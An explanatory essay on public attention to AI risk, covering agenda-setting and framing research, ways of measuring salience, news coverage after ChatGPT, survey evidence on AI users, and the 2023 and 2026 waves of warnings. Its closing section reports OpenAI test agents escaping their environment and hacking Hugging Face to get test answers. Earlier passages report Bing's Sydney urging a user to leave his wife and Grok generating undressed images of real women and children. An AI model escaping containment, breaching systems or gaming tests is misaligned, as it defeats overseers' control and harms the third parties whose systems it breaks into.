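# Public Attention to AI Risk and Who Is Heard in the Debate

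## What is public salience, and how is it measured?

Public salience is how much an issue occupies people's attention compared with other issues. AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause serious harm. The harms people have in mind range from lost jobs, fraud and biased decisions to existential risk, the risk that AI kills humanity or permanently takes away its control over its future. Whether AI risk has become more salient since 2022 depends on which harms one includes and how one measures attention.

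*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted the harms that English-language news outlets in 27 countries reported between January 2022 and October 2024 into six categories. Risks to society came up most, followed by risks to legal rights, unsafe content, cognitive risks, existential risks and environmental risks. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), a study of Swedish opinion articles, divided risks more coarsely into short-term risks, which were concrete and near, and long-term risks, which were hypothetical or existential. This division makes coding easier, but it puts speculation about the labour market decades from now in the same category as human extinction.

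Before late 2022, mostly specialists argued about AI's harms. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) reviews earlier studies, which found that press coverage of AI focused more on productivity and efficiency than on governance or ethics. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful language models, and much media attention then went to the fear of extinction. Other researchers, including Timnit Gebru, replied that the harms already happening deserved the attention. The European Parliament passed the European Union's AI law in March 2024. Warnings about AI became major news for a second time in 2026, and in December of that year researchers, companies, officials and the public still disagreed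 about what the problem was.

### Salience, concern and priority

Writers on public opinion often confuse salience with concern and priority. Concern is how worried people say in surveys that they are about an issue. Priority is how they rank it against other issues, for example when deciding how to vote. Someone can tell a pollster that she is very worried about AI, then not think about it again for a month and vote based on housing prices.

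Environmental protection is a real case of an issue that lost priority while public concern about it held up. *Environment an enduring concern*, a Resources for the Future review of about ten years of American polling, reported that support for environmental protection had lasted. Over the same years, pollution largely disappeared from the answers people gave when pollsters asked them to name the country's biggest problems.

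The political scientist Christopher Wlezien worked out why this happens. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that researchers who measure salience by asking for the "most important problem" facing the nation mix up two quantities. One is importance, the weight a person gives an issue when judging politicians. The other is how far the issue is a problem, which he defined as the distance between what the person wants and what the person gets. An important problem is the product of the two:

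importance × distance between what one wants and what one gets

A voter's most important problem is the issue with the largest product of weight and distance. Suppose a voter gives the economy a weight of 0.5, health care 0.3 and AI 0.2, and scores the distance on each from 0 to 10. If the distances are 3, 3 and 6, the products are 1.5, 0.9 and 1.2, and the voter names the economy. If the economy then improves, so that its distance falls to 2 and its product to 1.0, the voter names AI instead, even though neither AI nor the voter's view of it has changed.

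Wlezien found this pattern in American polling from 1973 to 2000. He used one indicator of the state of the economy and one of the threat from abroad, the second based on how many Americans disliked Russia. Together they accounted for about 73 per cent of the variation in how often people named economic problems, just under 60 per cent for foreign affairs, and about 68 per cent for everything else. AI belongs in that last group, so much of a rise in the number of people who name it may come from reduced concern about the economy or foreign affairs.

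### How news coverage moves attention

Few people can watch AI development first-hand, and much of what they know about its risks comes from the news. Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) tested the idea on the 1968 American presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not definitely decided how to vote, and asked them to name the main issues regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they coded the political content of nine newspapers, magazines and television news programmes that served the town. The more weight the outlets gave an issue, the more often voters named it. The correlation was 0.967 for prominent items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match.

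Those correlations look stronger than the evidence behind them. The published tables name only five issues, so the correlations seem to rest on very few data points, and they compare voters and outlets only as groups. For individual outlets, the correlation on prominent items ranged from 0.96 for the *New York Times* to 0.30 for *Time* and *Newsweek*. McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlations did not prove agenda-setting, since voters and editors might have been reacting to the same events. They thought this implausible because hardly any voter could observe a national campaign except through the media. That argument is weaker for AI, because people who use a chatbot at work every day form impressions of the technology from their own experience.

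Researchers have since disagreed about how much of the agenda-setting effect remains now that audiences choose among many channels. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a 2008 American argument that people pick outlets that suit their existing views, leaving little common agenda to set. They also cite Swedish research by Shehata and Strömbäck, who found that the public came to see issues as more important over time when traditional news covered them more. They found no such effect for issues low on the media's agenda.

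Agenda-setting concerns how much attention an issue gets. Researchers later extended it to the features of an issue that coverage brings out, which Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe as a move towards the study of framing. Most of this work starts from the definition in Entman's *Framing* (1993), that to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient in a text. Salience here is on a smaller scale, and means how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is to an audience. A frame may define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though many do only some of these. Suppose a bank replaces its clerks with software. Two reporters could use the same facts and frame the story differently. One may present it as an employer cutting costs at its workers' expense, which suggests labour law as a remedy. The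 other may present it as an early sign of machines that people cannot compete with, which suggests slowing the technology down.

Framing can change opinion greatly. Entman describes an experiment in which Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble. When the same outcome was described as 400 certain deaths, 22 per cent chose it. Entman also gives an example of what a frame leaves out, which matters as much. In the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, he observes, the news covered two remedies, war soon or sanctions probably followed by war, but not negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Coverage of an issue can therefore grow greatly while the range of remedies it discusses stays narrow.

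Officials partly determine where those limits fall. *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (Bennett, 1990) proposed that journalists tend to "index" the range of views in the news to the range in mainstream government debate. Critics outside government get a respectful hearing when prominent officials are already saying similar things, and lose it when officials agree with one another or fall silent. Bennett tested this on four years of *New York Times* coverage of American funding for the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. He also recounts telling the NBC anchor Tom Brokaw that the networks had dropped El Salvador once Congress reached a consensus on it, to which Brokaw replied by asking what the media were supposed to do after Congress stopped talking.

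Bennett's hypothesis has limits that bear on AI. He meant it for leading national outlets and for everyday news of policy and crises, and he exempted elections. He acknowledged that protesters also get into the news, usually through civil disobedience or lawbreaking that casts them in a bad light. The hypothesis is also harder to apply to a new technical subject, because officials may have little to say about it. In the Swedish opinion pages that Bruinsma and colleagues studied, academics wrote more of the articles on AI than politicians did. If reporters select views as those opinion editors do, the range of debate about AI may reflect the views of universities and companies as well as governments.

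*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes how public attention to an issue rises and falls in a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first a bad condition exists and alarms some experts, but the public takes little notice. Dramatic events then cause sudden public alarm, along with confidence that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, people realise what a solution would cost and who benefits from leaving things as they are. In the fourth, interest declines as people get discouraged, suppress the thought or grow bored. In the last stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, though the agencies and programmes set up at the height of interest usually persist.

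Downs thought that only some problems go through the issue-attention cycle. These problems tend to hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and have no exciting qualities or have lost them. Fraud and biased decisions by AI fit the first two conditions fairly well. Extinction does not fit the first, since it would hurt everybody. The third is doubtful for AI in general, because companies keep releasing new products, and by Downs's reasoning new excitement should delay the decline in public attention.

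Downs relied on his own perception of the environmental debate rather than on measurements. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the cycle in 2,071 changes to the organisation of the United States federal government between 1933 and 1982, such as the founding, replacement or abolition of an agency. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards. These figures measure government activity, which they found peaked during or just after the peak of public concern. This suggests that even if headlines about AI risk decline, the subject need not return to where it stood before 2022.

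### Four measures of attention

Researchers usually measure attention to an issue by counting news items, tracking internet searches, asking people how worried they are, or asking them to rank issues.

Counts of news items can go back years, but they depend on how researchers decide which articles are about AI. Allaham and colleagues began with 1,218,058 articles that matched any of 41 keywords. Keeping only national news outlets left 235,636 articles, and keeping only outlets with a usable rating of political bias left 163,314. Because of paywalls and dead links, they could download only 42,853 of these, so almost three quarters were lost for reasons unrelated to their content. A language model found negative effects of AI in 16,312 of the downloaded articles and listed 47,731 such effects, so counting harms gives a figure almost three times as large as counting articles. Piper and Pearman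 searched 12 news organisations for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" and got 48,201 hits, but only 8,924 were about AI, and some of the others were about Air India. For the Swedish opinion pages, 74 of 318 hits were about AI.

A plain count also gives a front-page lead the same weight as a short item deep inside the paper, although readers do not. McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, lists the cues people use to judge importance, including position on the page, headline size and, on television, the length of the report. A count reveals even less about tone. Piper and Pearman estimated that 33 per cent of North American articles on AI were negative, against 13 to 15 per cent in the Chinese, Indian and Middle Eastern outlets they studied. But 41 per cent of the North American articles on other subjects were negative. North American stories about AI were also 15 percentage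 points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson, and the gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative coverage was in general. The articles they studied run to September 2024.

Search volume records what people look up without being prompted. Mellon (2013), in *Where and When Can We Use Google Trends to Measure Issue Salience?*, points out that Google's figures come weekly and cover countries where pollsters seldom work. But Mellon also notes, in *Internet search data and issue salience*, that journalists and some researchers have used searches as a stand-in for public opinion without systematic evidence that searchers resemble the general public. It is also hard to tell why people searched for a term. The online guide *Google trends* gives the example of "jobs", which also catches people looking for Steve Jobs. The problem is worse for AI, because people who search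 for a chatbot by name usually want to use it.

*Capturing Curiosity* found that a search-based measure tracked *New York Times* coverage of health care, global warming and terrorism, which is some evidence that search volume measures public salience. But people may search for a topic because they have just read about it. To the extent that they do, search volume reflects news coverage and tells us little about the public's independent interest.

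Survey questions about concern ask the public directly, and a good sample makes the answers representative. But the question itself brings the issue to mind, even for people who had never thought about it, and a respondent can be very worried about ten issues at once. Wording also affects the answers. Entman cites American research on AIDS in which a majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. McCombs and Shaw's founding study of agenda-setting mixed concern with priority by asking voters, in a single question, what they were most concerned about and what the government should concentrate on.

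Ranking questions make respondents compare issues, which questions about concern do not. Mueller (1996) describes the "most important problem" question as a contest in which respondents must pick the most notable irritant from all the calamities in the news. An issue that half the country ranks third may hardly register in the results. Rankings can also miss strong worry about AI, because many of its harms already have other names. A clerk who fears that software will take her job may well answer "unemployment", and the pollster will file her answer under the economy.

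### One set of articles, two conclusions

Disputes about whether attention to AI risk is rising often depend on how attention is calculated. In an invented example, a group of newspapers publishes 100,000 items in each of two years. Articles on AI rise from 1,000 to 5,000, and those on AI risk rise from 50 to 200. Articles on AI risk therefore grow from 0.05% to 0.2% of all items but fall from 5% to 4% of articles on AI.

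| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All news items | 100,000 | 100,000 | none |
| Articles on AI | 1,000 | 5,000 | five times as many |
| Articles on AI risk | 50 | 200 | four times as many |
| Risk articles as a share of AI articles | 5% | 4% | down one percentage point |
| Risk articles as a share of all news | 0.05% | 0.2% | four times as large |

Salience compares an issue with other issues, so the relevant measure for AI risk is its share of all news, which has quadrupled. Its share of AI articles, which shows how the press presents AI, fell from one in 20 to one in 25 because coverage of AI as a whole grew faster than coverage of its dangers. A campaigner who says that attention to risk has quadrupled and a press critic who says that risk has lost ground are therefore both right, but only the campaigner is describing salience.

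Even the direction of the smaller change can depend on how articles are filtered. As AI spreads into ordinary products, more articles mention it in passing. If a closer reading leaves 900 articles that are really about AI in the first year and 3,000 in the second, and keeps every article on risk, then the share on risk rises from 5.6 per cent to 6.7 per cent, and the critic was wrong to say that risk had lost ground.

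## How do consumer AI products change attention to risk?

A consumer product can draw attention to AI risk in three ways. People may try it and see what AI can do. It may misbehave in front of its users, who share the evidence. Or somebody may blame it for an injury or a death, as parents who sue chatbot companies have done. All three require a technology that the public can see at work. *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare after exposure to ChatGPT* (Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues, 2025) points out that before 2022 AI was mostly an invisible part of daily life, and people had trouble forming a clear opinion of it. Loan applicants, for example, seldom saw the software that scored their applications. ChatGPT made AI visible by letting anyone with a web browser ask it questions.

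### The launch of ChatGPT as a news event

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had more than a million users within days, but most of the press took longer to cover it. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University counted mentions of ChatGPT in archives of online and television news, and the *Columbia Journalism Review* published the results in *How the media is covering ChatGPT*. Online coverage picked up in January and February 2023, when BuzzFeed said it would use ChatGPT to make content, Microsoft built a chatbot into its Bing search engine, and Google announced a rival called Bard. Television stations began running almost daily stories at about the same time, with the business channel CNBC ahead of the general news channels.

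The delay suggests that company announcements brought at least as much coverage as the public's own experiments. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told the Tow Center that reporting on this technology tends to follow what companies say it will do. Six months after the launch, ChatGPT was getting more coverage than virtual reality or deepfakes, and about as much as cryptocurrencies got in 2021, when the price of Bitcoin peaked.

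Mentions of a product do not show whether journalists wrote about its dangers. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) examined the content of articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. They used Google to collect the articles from 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. After removing duplicates and pages that did not discuss AI, they had 5,846 articles containing 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

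To find out what those sentences were about, the researchers used frame semantics, a method from linguistics. "Frame" has a narrower meaning here than in Entman's work on news. A semantic frame is a type of situation with fixed roles, such as one person warning another. One word in a sentence evokes the frame, and other parts fill the roles. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", "warning" evokes the frame *Warning*, the artists fill the role of speaker, and the rest of the sentence is the topic of the warning. A program trained on FrameNet, a database of frames and their roles compiled by linguists, found 420,155 frames in the sentences. The researchers compared how often each frame occurred before and after the launch. They also picked out by hand 19 frames related to danger, including *Warning*, *Weapon* and *Theft*.

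The average number of articles on AI rose from 132 a month to 842, just over a sixfold increase, although the paper's abstract puts the rise at tenfold. Coverage roughly tripled on BuzzFeed and grew about tenfold on the five Indian sites. The total number of semantic frames grew 7.6-fold, and the table compares this with the four danger-related frames whose share changed most.

| | Six months before | Six months after | Growth in number | Change in share of all frames |
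|---|---|---|---|---|
| All semantic frames | 48,972 | 371,183 | 7.6 times | – |
| *Warning* | 37 | 845 | 23 times | 3 times as large |
| *Risky situation* | 116 | 1,644 | 14 times | 1.9 times as large |
| *Being at risk* | 110 | 1,156 | 10.5 times | 1.4 times as large |
| *Predicament* (mostly the word "problem") | 98 | 452 | 4.6 times | fell to 0.6 of its former size |

Together, danger-related frames rose from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent of all frames, and the share of articles with at least one of them rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Based on the monthly averages, the number of such articles rose from about 50 to about 377 a month. If the share had stayed at 37.7 per cent, there would still have been about 317. So roughly four fifths of the increase came from growth in AI coverage overall, and the rest from a change in what journalists wrote about AI.

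Ryazanov and colleagues similarly distinguish people who read only about AI from general readers. Sentences that cast AI as a thinker or speaker fell from 3.2 to 2.3 per cent of sentences on AI, so people who read only about AI met them less often. General readers met them far more often, because the number of such sentences rose from 190 to 1,011.

An article can use a danger-related frame without presenting AI as the danger, for example when it describes software that spots tumours. Two of the researchers therefore read 200 sentences with such frames from each period. One judged AI to be the source of danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other in 31 and 67.5 per cent. Much of the increase came from sentences about particular uses of AI, such as email fraud and cheating in school exams. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified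 threats also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 per cent by the other's.

References to leaders and to statements also grew faster than the total. Ryazanov and colleagues infer that executives, politicians and experts played a larger part in the coverage, and they suspect that a commercial product strengthened the industry's already strong position in it. These counts are weaker evidence than the figures on danger because the researchers did not identify who was speaking, and in some of the later sentences the "speaker" was a chatbot.

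Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim to have shown that ChatGPT caused these changes in language. They compared two periods without a control group of outlets or countries that ChatGPT had not reached. Much else happened in the second period, including OpenAI's release of a stronger model, GPT-4, and the open letter calling for a pause, both in March 2023. The first period was an imperfect baseline because image generators such as DALL-E 2 had already attracted attention in the summer of 2022. Gathering articles through Google may also have exaggerated the growth, because Google seems to favour recent pages. Only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles in the collection dated from before the launch. Ryazanov and colleagues thought such biases too small to undermine the results.

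They think ChatGPT almost certainly caused the surge in coverage, with good reason. At most of the sites, between half and three quarters of the later articles on AI mentioned ChatGPT. The case that ChatGPT also changed the tone of coverage is weaker, because the pause letter alone would have put more warnings in the news.

Coverage also grew in other languages. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of Swiss news that mentioned AI tripled, and that members of the Swiss parliament raised the subject much more often.

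In Sweden, attention to AI risk grew mainly around near-term, concrete harms. Bruinsma and colleagues coded 74 opinion articles published from 2000 to October 2023. Of these, 31 argued about short-term risks, 11 argued about long-term risks, and 32 had no core argument about risk. Articles on short-term risk multiplied after the launch, while those on long-term risk increased only modestly in number. Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term articles, and people from industry wrote or co-wrote the other three. No politician or computer scientist wrote about long-term risk, and nine of the 14 articles by politicians had no core argument about risk. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term articles, so a single author had a large effect on this small count.

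The Swedish and English-language studies cover different genres, but in both, attention grew most for harms that readers could connect with a product already on the market. Readers don't need a theory of machine intelligence to understand, for example, that a pupil can hand in an essay written by AI.

### Sydney and Grok

Most chatbot misbehaviour stays private. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 53 per cent of 2,519 American adults surveyed in October 2025 agreed that they had seen AI give them a wrong answer that sounded real. Few of those answers can have made the news. An error becomes a story when it is strange or harmful enough to pass on and other people can see it in a screenshot or transcript.

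Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, published the transcript of a roughly two-hour conversation in which the chatbot used the name Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it. It generated messages declaring love for Roose and urging him to leave his wife. Other testers posted hostile or erratic replies they had received from the chatbot. Within days Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

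Reporters soon moved on from Bing to AI in general, but they wrote largely about whether the machine had an inner life. CJR collected alarmist headlines, including the *New York Times*'s "I Want to Be Alive" and another about "unhinged" messages from Microsoft's chatbot. Jenna Burrell, research director at the institute Data & Society, objected to stories that credited a tool with thinking and knowing. She thought journalists were missing the concentration of money and power among the few people who built and financed it. By that account, Sydney did raise attention to AI, but much of that attention went to a distraction.

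On the other hand, the maker's failure to keep the chatbot polite was evidence that companies were releasing products they did not fully control. People who fear a loss of control over AI could point to it without claiming that the chatbot felt anything. A similar debate was under way in Swedish newspapers that week. On 18 February 2023, two days after Roose's transcript appeared, *Göteborgs-Posten* ran an opinion article accusing leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. According to Bruinsma and colleagues, the article argued that techniques such as ChatGPT were a small step from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people. Six days later the paper printed an article whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". One of its writers, Moa Johansson, later co-wrote the Swedish study.

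Ryazanov and colleagues did not count stories about Bing separately, so their figures cannot isolate Sydney's effect. They do show that coverage of more distant fears grew little as a share of all AI coverage. The number of articles that mentioned AGI rose from 15 to 100 after ChatGPT's launch, but their share of articles on AI barely changed, at about 1.9 per cent. Some writers discuss extinction without using the term AGI, so the true share of articles that raise such fears may have changed more.

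Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, caused a scandal in late December 2025 and January 2026, when users of the social network X asked it to alter photographs of real women so that they appeared undressed or nearly so. Some of the pictures were of children. Grok posted the results in public replies, where anyone on X could see them, including the women themselves. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, a law on what online platforms must do about illegal and harmful content. X restricted the feature.

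The Grok scandal had victims, a company to hold responsible and laws that already applied, so officials could demand action without taking a view on where AI was heading. This made the response quick, but it also made it easy to treat the scandal as a matter of sexual abuse and platform regulation rather than of AI as a whole. Sydney had injured nobody, so there was little to discuss except what it implied about the technology. If these two cases are typical, episodes with identifiable victims will lead to more official action, and those without will lead to more speculation about AI in general.

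### Do people who use AI worry less?

Americans who use AI a lot are less gloomy about it than those who do not. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, gives results from surveys of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. Respondents in both surveys said what effect they expected AI to have on the United States over the next ten years. Non-users had not used AI in the past month, light users had used it up to "a few times", and heavy users had used it "many times" or almost every day.

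| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect a negative effect on the country, spring | 46% | 47% | 34% |
| Expect a negative effect on the country, summer | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Expect a positive effect on the country, summer | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Expect a negative effect on jobs, summer | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Expect a negative effect on privacy, summer | 68% | 69% | 69% |
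| Oppose new data centres in their area, summer | 64% | 60% | 60% |

The gap in general outlook remains after controlling for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion, according to *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, the centre's account of the summer survey. Heavy users have also heard more about AI, but when the researchers considered use and how much people had heard together, only use predicted a less negative outlook.

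The gap disappears on several concrete questions. Heavy users were as pessimistic as everybody else about jobs and privacy, and nearly as opposed to a data centre nearby. They were also not much less worried about their own livelihoods. The centre's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 41 per cent of employed people in the spring survey were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The published figures imply that, among people in work, this was true of about 46 per cent of non-users, 39 per cent of light users and 42 per cent of heavy users. Differences of this size are not meaningful, because the survey included little more than a hundred non-users in work.

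Using AI may reassure people, but it may also be that people who dislike AI avoid it, or that something else shapes both use and attitude, such as a job in which AI is helpful and poses little threat. The table therefore doesn't establish that experience calms people down, or that such an effect grew between spring and summer. Adjusting for education and income removes only the differences that the researchers measured, and they did not list a general liking for new technology among those factors.

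The change between the two surveys is even harder to interpret, because the groups did not contain the same people. The centre grouped respondents in each survey by their AI use in the past month, and the share who had not used AI rose from 16 to 21 per cent. A light user who grew disgusted with AI in April and stopped using it would have counted as a pessimistic non-user in June. Such moves would raise pessimism among non-users and lower it among light users, which is the pattern in the table, even if nobody changed their mind between the surveys about where AI was heading. Chance may also explain some of the change, since the figures for non-users have a margin of error of roughly eight or nine percentage points.

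Studies that question the same people repeatedly can separate these possibilities better. Of the Annenberg respondents, 1,241 took part in both surveys. Their general outlook hardly changed over the four months, as pessimism fell by 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. Their opposition to local data centres rose by 12.5 points in the same period, so their views on one part of the AI industry shifted without altering their general outlook. The centre's published results do not show whether people who started using AI between the surveys became less worried than those who did not.

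A Danish study comes closer to answering that. Isaksen and colleagues asked 5,899 people in central Denmark about AI in healthcare in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's launch, and again in 2024, when about 20 per cent said they had used ChatGPT. In 2022, 62 per cent of these future users already thought the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks, against 35 per cent of those who would not go on to use it. A survey taken only in 2024 would have found a similar gap, which readers could have mistaken for an effect of using ChatGPT.

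Isaksen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that using ChatGPT changed people's views, mainly among those who had been unsure. Of the people who answered "don't know" in 2022, 29 per cent of those who later used ChatGPT saw mostly benefits by 2024, compared with 14 per cent of non-users. After adjusting for age, sex, education and diabetes, they estimate that users had about three times the odds of making that change rather than staying unsure. People who already saw mostly benefits were also more likely to keep that view if they had used ChatGPT.

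The totals give less support to the idea that using ChatGPT reassures people. The share who saw mostly benefits fell by 5.8 points in both groups, from 61.5 to 55.7 per cent among users and from 35.1 to 29.3 per cent among non-users, so the gap between them was as wide after ChatGPT's release as before. The share who saw mostly risks rose slightly more among users, from 2.7 to 7.2 per cent, than among non-users, from 3.5 to 6.6 per cent. One possible explanation for the difference between these totals and the results for unsure people is that survey answers depend partly on the day they are given. Somebody who generally likes technology may tick "don't know" one year and return to a favourable answer the next, whether or not they have used a chatbot. Isaksen and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out other causes, such as what people had read about AI. Their respondents were also 65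 years old on average, about half had diabetes, and only 13 per cent of the users used ChatGPT often.

An experiment avoids the problem of who chooses to use AI, because the researchers decide who uses it. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 220 participants in April 2023, when many people had barely used such a system. Some participants had a short conversation with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model and the rest did not. The conversation made people less afraid of the chatbot and gave them a more realistic idea of its abilities. It also reduced fear of AI in familiar areas such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones, and it did not change their hopes for what AI might do for society. This is the best evidence that using AI can reassure people, and it suggests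 the reassurance is narrow. A single conversation may be a poor guide to the effects of three years of daily use at work.

Employees who use AI often at work tend to be more afraid that technology will replace them. *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, by Makridis, reports on four rounds of Gallup surveys of American employees between 2023 and early 2026. In most rounds, those who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as less frequent users to think it very likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years. Makridis argues that workers who see AI speed up their tasks start to wonder whether their employer still needs them.

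This is plausible, but fear could also lead to use, since a worker who fears replacement has a good reason to learn the tool. People in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks are also likely both to use it more and to have more to fear. Gallup followed the same workers over time, but the results Makridis reports from this comparison mostly concern management. The link between frequent use and fear was 6.8 points weaker among workers who felt most respected, and 11.1 points weaker among those who felt their employer cared about their wellbeing.

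Across the whole sample in Annenberg's summer survey, people who used AI more tended to be more optimistic about it, but adults under 30 both used it more and were more pessimistic than those aged 65 and over. Of the younger group, 37 per cent were heavy users and 47 per cent expected AI to harm the country, compared with 21 per cent and 30 per cent of the older group. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* found that young adults' concern was still rising in June 2026.

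People in Denmark and Switzerland did not become more relaxed about AI as chatbots spread, which suggests that using AI does not strongly reassure people. Baumann and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and a similar number seventeen months later, in the summer of 2023, asking whether they would accept AI in seven kinds of decision. The proportion of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 23 to 30 per cent, and support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18 to 26 per cent. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven cases. Baumann and colleagues describe an association with the boom in AI products, but news about those products boomed at the same time. Isaksen and colleagues suspect that the news may matter more, and that opinion could shift with whichever findings about ChatGPT the mainstream media pick up, regardless of people's own experience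 with it.

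## How did warnings become major news in 2023 and 2026?

Warnings about AI have filled the news twice since ChatGPT appeared. This matters if, as the Danish researchers suspected, the news shapes opinion of AI more than people's own use of it does. The first wave ran from the end of March to the end of May 2023, and the second began with a security incident in July 2026 and peaked in the second week of September. Both contained media moments, events that bring an issue to many outlets and audiences within days. Several people took part in both waves, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. In 2023 they signed a one-sentence statement about extinction that committed them to nothing, and in 2026 they said publicly that their industry should slow down.

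### Nine weeks in 2023

In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which had been released about a week earlier. If they refused, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Most newspapers covered the letter a week after its date. Early signatories included Yoshua Bengio, winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science; Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI; and Elon Musk. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. The letter's concerns included propaganda, lost jobs and machines that might replace humanity, so editors could connect it to almost any fear about AI.

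Some coverage was about the letter itself. A few early signatures turned out to be fake, including one in the name of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who disagreed with the letter. On 30 March, a reporter drew laughter at a White House briefing with a question about a magazine article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thought the letter was too mild and expected superhuman AI to kill everyone.

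No company paused. Altman said the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had no good use for the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared looking for alignment problems in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

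On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton, then 75, had shared a Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun for work on neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT. He had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies while still an employee. He told the newspaper that a part of him regretted his life's work. His fears ranged from fake images and lost jobs to machines that would overtake human intelligence sooner than he had expected. The letter had called for a pause, but Hinton made no particular demand. The same day, he corrected the impression that he had left in protest, posting that he wanted to speak freely and that Google had acted very responsibly. Broadcasters in several countries then interviewed him. His warning probably stayed in the news longest of the three because he could keep giving interviews.

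The third came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to make preventing human extinction by AI a priority comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. Several hundred researchers and executives signed, among them Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind. The organisers kept it to 22 words to avoid disagreement among the signatories, according to techyes' *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against 'risk of extinction'*. A newspaper could print the whole statement in the space of a headline, and heads of rival companies could sign it without accepting any limit on what they built. In Entman's terms, the statement defined a problem but left out the cause and the remedy.

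It is uncertain how long the attention lasted, because nobody appears to have published a count of the articles or searches that each of these events prompted. Ryazanov and colleagues' figures stop at about the time of the extinction statement and do not separate the letter or Hinton from other news. Allaham and colleagues' study covers all three warnings, but it found that the press reported most other kinds of harm more often than existential risk over that period. Politicians were still discussing AI risk in November 2023, when the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

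In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI "doomerism", which he considered prone to exaggerated language, had peaked between 2023 and 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). Less than eight months later, an essay of his own helped revive the subject.

### The incident at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little or no human direction. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had told law enforcement and did not know which model was behind the attack.

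Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) admitted that the agents were running on its own models, one of them unreleased. Its staff had been testing how well the models could hack. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. At a media round table two days later, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about it.

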